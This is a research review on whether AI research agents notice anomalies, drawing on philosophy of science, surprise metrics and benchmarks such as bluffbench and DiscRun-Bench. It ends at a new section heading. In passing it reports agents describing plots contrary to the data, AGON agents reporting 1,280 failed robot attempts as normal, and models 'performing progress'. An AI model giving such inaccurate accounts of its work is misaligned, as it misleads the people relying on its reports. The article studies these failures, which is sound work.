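# Can AI Research Agents Learn to Notice Anomalies and Direct Their Own Inquiry?

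## What noticing an anomaly and directing an inquiry involve

An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that investigates a question over many steps. It searches for documents or runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers have built such agents to review literature, analyse data and run machine-learning experiments. Good human researchers do all of this, but they also notice when a result does not fit, work out whether the misfit matters, and use it to decide what to look at next. These skills are harder to specify. How far AI agents have them is an open question, as is whether training or better design would help. The answer matters for plans to have agents research AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), where a wrong result can be hard to catch.

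An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what the observer's current beliefs predict. Self-directed inquiry means choosing each step based on what one has learned so far, instead of working through sources or tasks in a fixed order.

### Agents, scaffolds and twenty sources

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot search the web itself, but it can write a request for a search, which other software carries out before feeding the result back as new text. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle, calling tools, reading results and choosing the next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for programmers, separates the scaffold, which is the instructions, tool descriptions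 and memory that the model works from, from the harness, which is the code that runs the loop and determines when it ends. According to the glossary, practitioners use the words inconsistently. The same model can behave very differently under different scaffolds, in the broad sense of all the software around the model, so when an agent fails a test, the fault may lie with either the model or the scaffold.

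One common type is the "deep research" agent, which reads widely on the web and writes a report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives such an agent only three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. The agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of documents, then uses the question and those documents to write its report. According to the paper, the main difficulty is reconciling sources, more than finding obscure facts. Under this definition, what the agent reads in one document need not affect which document it opens next.

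Suppose someone asks whether a household filter removes lead from tap water, and a search returns twenty sources. The second is a laboratory test in which the filter removed 95% of the lead. The fourth is a survey in which homes with the filter had as much lead in their water as homes without it. One agent summarises all twenty sources in order and concludes that the evidence is mixed. Every sentence in its report could be accurate, and the person who asked would still not know whether to buy the filter. Another agent stops at the survey because its result contradicts the laboratory test. The agent looks up how old the cartridges in the surveyed homes were, learns that most were long past their replacement date, and spends the rest of its effort on how fast cartridges wear out. It may never open half of the twenty sources.

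Some scaffolds make that stop at the survey very unlikely. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent in which a finding in one paper can add a sub-question or change which sub-question comes next. It also warns that if the report-writing component drafts section by section from free-text notes, two papers with contradictory values may never appear in the same context window, the text the model can take in at once. The model then cannot notice the conflict.

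A shared memory can help agents connect conflicting passages. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) includes a task in which agents audit software documentation for planted contradictions. In one case, run on Claude-5-Sonnet, an installer shrank files from 960 megabytes to 400 according to one passage and to 720 according to an altered one. One of four agents recorded the figure from the first passage in a shared store at step 2. At step 218, another agent read the altered passage, used its sentence to search the store, got the earlier note as the top result and reported the contradiction. An agent working alone missed it. However, the researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the agents knew they were looking for contradictions, so it is evidence more about memory than about noticing something unprompted.

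### The steps of an inquiry

The agent that stopped at the survey did several different things, which are easy to run together:

1. Forming an expectation. After the laboratory test, the agent expects less lead in homes with filters.
2. Noticing. It registers that the survey conflicts with this, though nobody told it to look for conflicts.
3. Diagnosis. The misfit could be an error (someone swapped two columns), noise (the survey covered too few homes) or a discovery (the filter fails in ordinary use).
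4. Choosing the next observation. The age of the cartridges would help to tell these apart. Another laboratory test of a new filter would not.
5. Revising beliefs. The agent becomes less confident that the filter works in people's homes.
6. Choosing the question. "How long does a cartridge last?" has become more useful than the question it started with.
7. Stopping. It drops a line of inquiry that is going nowhere, and it ends the whole inquiry when more reading would probably not change the answer.

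Dividing an inquiry into steps is useful because an agent can fail at any one step while doing well at the others, though real inquiries loop back and skip steps.

Noticing an anomaly requires an expectation. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish novelty from surprise, which psychologists and engineers often treat as the same thing. An observer detects novelty by checking its memory for whether it has met the thing before. To be surprised, it has to compare what happened with what it expected, so even a familiar thing can be surprising if it turns up in the wrong place. An agent with no expectation about the homes can tell that the survey is new to it, but not that the survey is odd.

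To test whether an agent notices conflicts, someone has to decide what counts as one. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) provides a rubric in which sources conflict in substance if they contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different numbers or dates, or take clearly opposing positions. Differences of wording or detail do not count. An agent that blends conflicting sources into a single conclusion without qualification receives the verdict "conflict missed". This is a sensible test of the finished answer, but a judge who sees only the sources and the answer cannot distinguish an agent that never noticed the conflict from one that noticed it and left it out.

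Having the right evidence does not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. In *DRNOISE* (July 2026), researchers exposed deep research agents to one plausible but misleading document. The agents often adopted its false conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, in some cases after they had already retrieved the decisive evidence against it.

Another component is uptake, which means letting an observation change one's beliefs or next action. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026) examined step-by-step records of agents working on scientific tasks. In 68% of these records, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but designed no experiment to test it. The agent formed a hypothesis from evidence in 65% of the records, but revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. So these agents could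 form ideas from data but were weaker at testing them and revising beliefs. The percentages depend on how another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labeled each step, and on the agents writing down what they were doing.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) illustrates the limitation of relying on what agents write down. An agent with an ordinary planning scaffold used 83% of its steps for tests and none for updating a belief. It may have been updating silently, and the paper claims only that explicit revision did not appear in those runs. When a scaffold required the agent to record hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs, it went through the whole cycle. A scaffold can therefore supply a step the agent would otherwise leave out, or at least leave unwritten. The scaffold in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) goes a little further. It records unresolved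 conflicts and gaps in explanation and uses them to guide what the agent explores.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compares how two agents investigating a new material choose their next observation. One generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its notes. The other keeps several rival hypotheses, predicts how each candidate experiment would turn out under each of them, and runs the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most on average (the one with the highest expected information gain). Both agents interact with the world and may have a memory, but only the second uses what it has learned to decide what to do next.

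Amayuelas and colleagues also divide research into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and they argue that developers have concentrated on answering. Theirs is a position paper about how people have designed agents, and it doesn't measure what agents can do. The division still explains why choosing the question deserves its own step. An agent could handle the filter survey perfectly and still depend on a person to tell it that filters were worth asking about.

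### Peirce, Kuhn and Yudkowsky on surprise

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that surprise starts a form of reasoning he called abduction, in which we adopt a hypothesis because it would explain something. His lecture *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* describes the pattern. We observe a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect that A is true. This is only a suspicion, which further work has to test. In the filter case, C is the lead in the homes and A is the worn-out cartridges.

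Peirce's schema has a well-known difficulty as an account of discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* takes the objection from Harry Frankfurt, who asked in 1958 what is logical about inventing a hypothesis. The premise that A would explain C already contains A, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of A beforehand, as Peirce himself acknowledged. His schema is better read as an account of when a hypothesis deserves attention, and it leaves open where hypotheses come from. An agent could therefore notice an anomaly and get stuck because it has no candidate explanation.

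In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argues that discovery begins with the awareness that nature has violated an expectation. In 1895 Wilhelm Roentgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. He stopped that work and spent seven weeks investigating the glow, which turned out to come from X-rays. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow earlier without discovering anything.

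Kuhn illustrates how expectation gets in the way of noticing anomalies with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They briefly showed people playing cards, including some impossible ones, such as a red six of spades. At first people named these as normal cards without hesitation. With longer exposures they began to sense that something was wrong, and most eventually identified the cards correctly. But even at forty times the exposure people needed to recognize normal cards, more than 10% of the impossible ones still went unidentified. But Kuhn also thought that novelty usually emerges only for someone who knows precisely what to expect, because a vague expectation is hard to violate.

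Expectations also shape the tests that people choose. When Joseph Priestley had oxygen in his laboratory, he mixed it with nitric oxide in the standard proportion. This routine test could not have shown that the gas was new. It left about as much residue as ordinary air would, and Priestley took the gas for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, he tried other proportions and found almost no residue.

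Researchers should not chase every misfit. In another chapter, *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn recalls that for sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the Earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that Newton's theory could stand. Astronomers were just as patient about a discrepancy in the motion of Mercury, but that one disappeared only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory. It is hard to see what rule, available at the time, they could have used to distinguish the mathematical error from the flaw in the theory.

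Kuhn thought there was probably "no fully general answer" to what makes an anomaly worth close scrutiny, and that a scientist who examined every one would seldom get significant work done. He described anomalies that became pressing because they called a fundamental part of a theory into question, blocked a practical application such as the design of a calendar, or had resisted solution for a long time. The number of anomalies an AI agent flags is therefore a poor measure of its skill, since an agent that stopped at every discrepancy among twenty sources would be about as unhelpful as one that never stopped.

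Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, offers personal advice about noticing in his essay *Your Strength as a Rationalist*. He describes a man in a chat room who said that a friend had called an ambulance for chest pains, and that the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. This confused Yudkowsky, who believed that paramedics always had to take such patients to hospital, but he dismissed his confusion by reasoning that medical professionals are usually right. The friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky concludes that one should be "more confused by fiction than by reality", and that when an explanation feels forced, either one's model is false or the story is wrong. In terms of the steps above, he noticed the anomaly but failed to diagnose it.

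A commenter under the essay objected that people remember ignoring hunches that proved correct but forget the hunches that proved wrong. This objection to the anecdote seems fair, and it also applies to tests of AI agents. A test that contains only anomalies will reward an agent for being suspicious of everything, so a good test also needs ordinary evidence that the agent should leave alone.

### Measuring surprise

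Two quantities make "surprising" precise, and they can disagree sharply. One of them, surprisal, measures how improbable an observation was. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* gives the standard definition, in which P(D) is the probability that the observer gave to the data D before seeing it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(D)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of that probability adds 1 bit.

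Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from the prior, the probabilities P(M) that the observer gives to each hypothesis M beforehand. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior, the probabilities P(M|D) after the observer has seen the data:

P(M|D) = P(D|M) × P(M) / P(D)

Bayesian surprise is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

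Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂( P(M|D) / P(M) )

The sum runs over all the hypotheses, and the result is again in bits if the logarithms are base 2. It is zero if the posterior equals the prior.

In the water filter example, let H be the hypothesis that the filter works in ordinary homes, and suppose the agent gives H a probability of 0.9 after the laboratory test. The agent thinks that a survey showing no difference in lead has a probability of 0.05 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. The total probability of such a survey is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095, so its surprisal is −log₂ 0.095, or about 3.4 bits. The posterior for H is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, down from 0.9. The Bayesian surprise is 0.474 × log₂(0.474/0.9) + 0.526 × log₂(0.526/0.1), or about 0.82 bits.

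If a computer draws a random number from 1 to 1,024 and prints 617, that result had a probability of 1 in 1,024, so its surprisal is 10 bits, about three times that of the survey. But 617 was equally likely whether or not the filter works, and whether or not any other hypothesis the agent holds about the world is true. The posterior therefore equals the prior, and the Bayesian surprise is zero. An agent that investigated whatever had the highest surprisal would spend its time on random numbers.

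| Observation | Surprisal | Average surprisal expected beforehand | Probability of H, before and after | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, prior of 0.9 | 3.4 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.9 → 0.47 | 0.82 bits |
| Same survey, prior of 0.999 | 4.3 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.999 → 0.990 | 0.02 bits |
| Random number from 1 to 1,024 | 10 bits | 10 bits | no change | 0 bits |

In the middle row, an agent that began almost certain of H finds the survey more improbable than the moderate agent did, but it hardly changes its mind, so its Bayesian surprise is close to zero. Itti and Baldi stress that the same data can carry different amounts of surprise for different observers. This is reasonable as a definition, but it means that a low score can reflect either well-founded confidence or stubbornness.

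There is some evidence that Bayesian surprise tracks human attention. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that a simple model rated as more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84% for targets that all four viewers of a clip picked at the same time. Bayesian surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers. The two measures differ on a shower of random coloured pixels, for example, because every frame is full of outliers but the viewer soon stops learning anything new. In a later article with the same title, Itti and Baldi (2009) state that data are surprising only if they substantially affect beliefs, however rare the data are.

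They also argue that an observation which is very improbable under both of two rival hypotheses is a false positive, because it does not help to choose between them. That is correct for a fixed set of hypotheses, but Roentgen's glowing screen was presumably improbable under every account of the apparatus he had in mind. Measured over those accounts alone, the glow might have carried almost no Bayesian surprise, yet it was important because it showed that he needed a new account.

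The third column of the table suggests a way to distinguish such a case from the random number. An observer can calculate in advance the average surprisal to expect, which is called entropy. The random number had 10 bits of surprisal and the observer expected 10, so the number was not anomalous. If an observation's surprisal is far above the average under every available hypothesis, the right hypothesis may be missing from the list. The observer then needs Peirce's abduction to come up with a new hypothesis, because Bayes' theorem only redistributes belief among existing ones.

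Applying any of this to a language model requires a way to estimate its beliefs. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, ask the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after it is given an experiment's result, and estimate the prior and posterior from the share of yes answers. They use "surprisal" differently, to mean that the model's expected belief has crossed a threshold, not that an improbable event has occurred.

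## Whether models report evidence that contradicts their expectations

An agent shows that it has noticed an anomaly when it mentions it without being told to look for one. When an agent doesn't mention an anomaly, the reason is harder to determine. The model may have failed to see the anomaly, let a strong expectation override the evidence, or registered the anomaly but left it out because the task didn't call for it. Better vision would not fix the last of these, so the most useful tests help to separate the three causes. Researchers also test whether an agent acts on what it notices, for example by planting a complete solution in its workspace.

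### Plots that contradict common knowledge

Cars with more horsepower usually travel fewer miles on a gallon of fuel. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, tested whether models would report data that contradicts this pattern. They took mtcars, a small table of car data that comes with the programming language R, and secretly replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus its own. In the altered data, fuel efficiency rises with horsepower. They then asked models to plot the two variables and describe the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that efficiency falls as horsepower rises, the opposite of what the plot showed.

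Couch and Altman build data-analysis agents at the software company Posit, and they turned the trick into a benchmark called bluffbench. It has three conditions:

- Mocked. The researchers alter well-known datasets such as mtcars. The original benchmark had 11 of these samples.
- Intuitive. The researchers invent data and give the columns names that suggest a relationship the data lack. The original had 13 samples. In one, exam scores show almost no overall relation to weekly study hours, but they jump for students who study between 20 and 25 hours.
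- Baseline. The columns have names like x and y, so the model has little to expect.

The original three models described the mocked plots correctly at most about 10% of the time, and the intuitive plots 50% to 65% of the time. Couch and Altman did not find even the results on the intuitive plots encouraging, because they thought a typical data scientist would have much better than even odds of spotting the jump in exam scores.

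The three models tested in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) could read a scatterplot as long as they had no strong belief about what it should contain, so an inability to read plots does not explain these failures. Claude Opus 4.5 described 92% of the baseline plots correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. The models did about as well or better when they received only the image, without writing the plotting code themselves.

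Altman and Couch tried several fixes. In one, they had the model write itself a memo about the plot's visual features, ignoring the axis labels, before it interpreted the plot. In another, they let it reason at length. Neither helped on the mocked plots, though the memo raised the score on the intuitive ones to 92%. Couch had earlier found that telling models to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge made little difference.

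In the most revealing attempted fix, a second copy of the same model saw the plot but not the conversation, and passed a written description to the main model. In one altered dataset, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. The second copy described the falling price correctly, but the main model still reported that price rises with size. The researchers also inserted the correct description at the start of the main model's answer. Scores improved, but mostly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text, which the main model then ignored or contradicted.

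If a model is almost certain how horsepower relates to fuel use, then by Bayes' theorem it can reasonably doubt a plot that slopes the wrong way before it gives up that belief. It should then report the unexpected slope and say that something may be wrong with the data. These models described a slope that was not there, so the user would have had no reason to check anything.

Newer models did what the repairs could not. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, list each model that set a record on the mocked plots:

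| Model | Release | Score on mocked plots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The last figure probably understates Fable 5's performance, because most of the samples it failed had triggered a biology safety filter, which passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman believe a human data scientist would score near 100%, but they do not report testing any.

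They also give reasons to distrust the rise. By 2026 the benchmark and their posts about it could have entered the training data, and a model might recognise the test. The set-up was also artificial, with a single plotting tool and a clean request at the start of the conversation. Some later evidence eases this worry. Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, report that the same trick mostly failed to fool current models in longer and messier sessions. The researchers then reversed the test by having the model transform the data itself and tampering with the result so that the plot showed the original relationship. A model that had just flipped a variable had good reason to expect a flipped plot, yet models reliably pointed out that the change seemed to have had no effect.

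The scaffold also affected scores on the intuitive plots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored higher in Posit's data-analysis assistant than in the minimal set-up, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same in both. Couch and Altman attribute the improvement to some combination of effects from the assistant's prompts, but do not isolate which part helps.

### Subtle flaws in an ordinary analysis

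Real data problems are usually subtler than an inverted relationship between horsepower and fuel use. In July 2026 Altman and Couch released bluffbench2, which hides flaws that could plausibly arise in practice: a stuck sensor, two tables joined wrongly, swapped columns, mixed units. One sample plots patients' body mass index against their cholesterol. About thirty points in the noisy cloud lie exactly on a straight line, because the cholesterol values from one study site are estimates rather than measurements.

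The model works as an agent that can run R code. It first handles a few routine requests unrelated to the flaw, and the scaffold adds irrelevant automatic reminders to the user's messages, as commercial coding agents do. Then the user asks for the plot that contains the flaw. The agent earns a full point if it mentions the flaw in its reply. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the agent earns half a point for mentioning the flaw then.

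Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score, 16%, and no OpenAI model exceeded 10%. The researchers deliberately made these flaws harder to see than those in the mocked plots, so the drop from 73% doesn't mean that models got worse. Opus 4.8 consistently caught the flaw in an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, which had about fifty points on the line. Altman and Couch think that an attentive data analyst would excel at the test, but they did not measure this.

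They conclude that models struggle here because they cannot see the flaws well enough, not because they see them and keep quiet. Models reliably mention the flaws when these are somewhat more obvious. The scoring rule also supports this conclusion. Even if every point behind the 16% were a half point, the best models would have mentioned the flaw in only about a third of the samples. In the other two-thirds, they did not mention it even when the user asked what they saw. If they had noticed the flaws and kept quiet, they should have mentioned more of them when asked.

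In Altman and Couch's test, models sometimes added a fitted trend line to a plot without being asked, and nearly every model caught a smaller share of the flaws in plots with a line. Fable 5 caught about a quarter of the flaws in plots without a line and none in plots with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from about a quarter to under a tenth. Perhaps a model that has drawn a trend line treats the trend as the finding and stops checking the points. Altman and Couch write that the test draws on models' tendency to "perform progress", meaning to act out an analysis that is going smoothly.

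The line could also lower detection simply by making flaws harder to see. A fitted line and its shaded band cover part of the plot and can easily hide points that happen to lie on a line. The lines also weren't assigned at random. Models typically add them to scatterplots, where flaws may be harder to see than in other charts. To settle this, one could save each plot with and without the line, show both versions to a fresh copy of the model, and ask directly whether anything looks wrong. If the fresh copy found the flaws in the plain version, difficulty seeing them would not be the main problem. For now, that difficulty seems likely to explain most of the low scores. But the agent chose to draw the lines, so what it could see depended partly on its own habits of analysis.

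Scores had barely moved a month later. In August, Posit (2026) reported 13.46% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, against 16.35% for the two leaders. These percentages match 7 and 8.5 points out of 52, so the gap may be a point and a half. The highest score on the mocked plots rose from 39% to 67% between March and May 2026, so low scores from the summer are weak evidence about models released since. In response to the original bluffbench findings, Posit has its own assistant run only a little code at a time during open-ended analysis and then report to the user.

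### Narrow instructions and the invisible gorilla

People also miss conspicuous things when they are busy with something else. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris had people watch a film and count the passes between basketball players. Roughly half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and experts experience it too. In a 2013 experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized gorilla added to the image, though many of them had looked straight at it. In another study, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when they were considering whether the patient had a melanoma.

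In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases as text, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Four models received all 64 cases and three more received 24 of them, with each case given under three instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report the nodule and mention nothing else. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged whether each answer included the second finding.

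This design compares a model with itself on the same case, which removes much of the doubt about whether a model that omits a finding could have found it. If the model reports the finding under the open instruction, it can evidently find it. The "inattentional gap" is the share of those cases in which the model omits the finding under a narrower instruction.

Under the open instruction, reporting was close to perfect. The narrower instructions gave these rates:

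| Model | Cases | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Nodule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.83–0.96 |

For Gemini and Opus, Shin gives one range for both narrow instructions. GPT-5 often used up its reasoning allowance before answering, which left only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up and 21 for the strict instruction. The judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin reran the work-ups three weeks later and had the judges read full answers, the two GPT-4o models mentioned the second finding in about 20% of cases. The rates in the table may therefore be somewhat low, but the gap is still very large.

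One objection is that the models were merely following instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, and that experimenters use instructions to narrow attention. This shows a similarity between the two cases but does not fully answer the objection. People who miss the gorilla typically deny having seen it when asked afterwards. The language models were given the second finding in plain words, so a model that leaves it out may well have registered it.

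The objection seems right for the strict instruction. If the user tells a model to mention only the nodule and it does so, it has followed orders, and we learn little about what else it noticed. The focused instruction, however, asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule without forbidding a warning that the patient may be about to die. A competent radiologist would give that warning, and GPT-4o usually did not. Even if the model had detected the finding, someone reading a report that omitted it would not have learned of it.

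Two further results suggest that these models registered the finding but left it out of their answers. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one narrow question, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the second finding. With three, answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, apparently because a longer answer had room for it. If the extra questions had used up limited attention, Haiku should have done worse. The GPT-4o models never mentioned the finding, regardless of the number of questions.

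Opus 4.8 still reported the second finding in 96% of cases when Shin told it that mentioning any other finding would count as failing the task. Under the ordinary strict instruction, it introduced one such warning as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". It had evidently registered both the finding and the instruction, and gave priority to the finding. Shin suspects that developers weight obedience and safety warnings differently in training. GPT-5 omitted the finding every time despite its capacity for extended reasoning, so greater capability alone did not ensure that these models reported it. Several of the models were already old when Shin tested them in June 2026.

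The version with images is closer to the original gorilla experiment. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked four models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of images and Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of images. The 48 test images came from only 12 originals, of which two were duplicates and two were not X-rays. Excluding these did not change the direction of the results. A star pasted on a lung is also much easier to define than a real abnormality, and in a pilot with real abnormalities, the judges disagreed with each other.

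Shin also used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a critic. Given an open instruction, it reread 24 of the written cases alongside GPT-4o mini's narrow reports. None of those reports had mentioned the second finding, and the critic restored it in all 24. A model assigned to look for omissions could easily recover the information, which makes adding a critic an attractive remedy.

### Hazards in messier work

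Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* tests whether agents asked only to prepare raw data for analysis also warn about hazards that nobody has named. For instance, a file on the S&P 500 share index may lead an analyst to study only the companies that survived, which overstates past returns. The benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten groups of tasks. Tasks in the same group use the same data, but only some hint at a particular hazard. Chen and Arifuzzaman score warnings separately from correct data, so an agent that produces the right table without a warning gets credit only for the table.

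The agents' miss rates depended heavily on the kind of hazard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of 19 problems with units, and Haiku 4.5 missed one of 19. When the documentation supplied with the data did not match the file's format, Sonnet missed 18 of 19 cases and Haiku missed all 18 of its cases. Checking units is a standard part of data cleaning, but to spot a documentation mismatch, the agent has to compare the file with its documentation.

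Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Haiku in a scaffold that made it plan before working and check its answer afterwards, without naming the hazards in the data. The share of hazards it warned about rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and from 0.57 to 0.74 for hazards that the prompt had not hinted at. They infer that much silent failure arises because the agent's routine includes no step for considering hazards. The size of the gain is uncertain because in 22 of 147 runs without the scaffold, Haiku gave an otherwise acceptable answer in the wrong format, and the researchers could not recompute the warning rate with the format corrected. Two weaker models gained nothing from the scaffold.

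*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents propose ideas, run experiments and write papers, and reports a failure it calls anomaly blindness. In a robotics project, a trained control policy never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was reported as completing normally and the agents raised no concern. In other experiments, the agents accepted videos as evidence of valid runs even though the videos showed grippers closing on empty air and objects floating.

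Their explanation is that noticing requires comparing an observed pattern with an expected one, and that the system has no internal model of what to expect. This is hard to reconcile with bluffbench, where early models had such firm expectations that they ignored the plot. Models may have strong expectations about cars and diamonds, which are common in their training data, but few about how often a half-trained robot should touch a block. Or the agents may have been able to say what to expect if asked, but never compared that with what they observed.

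Sun and colleagues found no prompt or reviewing agent that fixed the problem and concluded that a person has to keep watch. Shin's critic did much better, but Shin had stated every omitted finding plainly in the case, whereas a reviewer of the robot runs would have had to realise that contact with the object was worth checking. Sun and colleagues give examples from their own deployments, without rates or controls, and call the result a snapshot of the models available in mid-2026.

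### Counting false alarms

It would be easy to build an agent that never misses an anomaly, since it could flag everything. Kuhn's warning about scientists who examine every anomaly therefore has an arithmetical side. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 observations, of which 10 are anomalous. It flags 90% of the anomalies (its hit rate) and 5% of the ordinary observations (its false-alarm rate). That gives 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. In general, if anomalies make up a share b of observations, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

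share of flags that are right = H × b / (H × b + F × (1 − b))

Because ordinary observations far outnumber anomalies, the false-alarm rate F affects the share of correct flags far more than the hit rate H does. Raising H from 90% to 100% increases that share only to about 17%. Cutting F from 5% to about 0.9% instead would make half of the flags correct.

The same arithmetic makes Shin's critic look less impressive. On 24 cases with nothing critical to find, it raised 3 false alerts. None involved an invented acute finding (one, for example, disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule), but each would have taken up a doctor's time. At that rate, if one report in a hundred omitted something critical and the critic caught every omission, about one alert in thirteen would be right. But 24 cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and it could easily be 3% or 30%.

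Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that flags at random has a d′ of zero, and one that simply flags things more readily raises both rates without necessarily raising d′. The hypothetical agent in the example, whose flags are wrong 85% of the time when anomalies are rare, has a d′ of about 2.9. When Shin tested the four image models under the open instruction, including on images without a star or disc, their d′ ranged from 1.38 to 2.32. They could detect the objects, but all of them were less sensitive than the hypothetical agent.

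Most tests of whether models notice anomalies don't count false alarms. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) does, using everyday photographs and screenshots collected from Reddit.

| Test | Does the prompt ask for anomalies? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| bluffbench | No | Not measured; every familiar dataset has an alteration |
| bluffbench2 | No | Not part of the score |
| DiscRun-Bench | Only in versions with hints | Not measured; rates cover real hazards only |
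| Shin, written cases | Open instruction asks for all findings | Measured for the critic only: 3 in 24 |
| Shin, chest images | Open instruction asks for anything unexpected | 0% while counting ribs; under the open instruction, 0–18% for the Claude models and 36% for GPT-4o |
| CAVE | Yes | Lower the score |

CAVE has 309 images with something wrong in them and 52 normal ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues asked models to describe any anomalies and scored them by F1, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of reported anomalies that are real. GPT-4o did best, scoring 51% on a plain prompt and 57% when it reasoned in several steps. Among its errors, it reported a missing chair in a picture where every place had one. These models are old and the prompt told them to look for anomalies, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's models notice anomalies unprompted.

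The mix of images also inflates the scores of models that flag anomalies freely, because 86% of the images contain one. An agent that flags 90% of anomalies and 5% of normal observations would have an F1 of about 94% on such a mix, but about 26% if one observation in a hundred were anomalous. The models in CAVE did much better when given a correct description of the anomaly, explaining why it was odd in 81% to 91% of cases. They therefore mostly had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when they had to find the anomaly themselves.

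## Whether agents act on the evidence they find

An agent can have decisive evidence in its context and ignore it. In the bluffbench tests, for example, some models received a correct description of a plot and then contradicted it. Testing whether agents use evidence is hard because researchers have to show both that the evidence was in the agent's context and that a sensible agent would have used it.

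### Leaving the answer in the workspace

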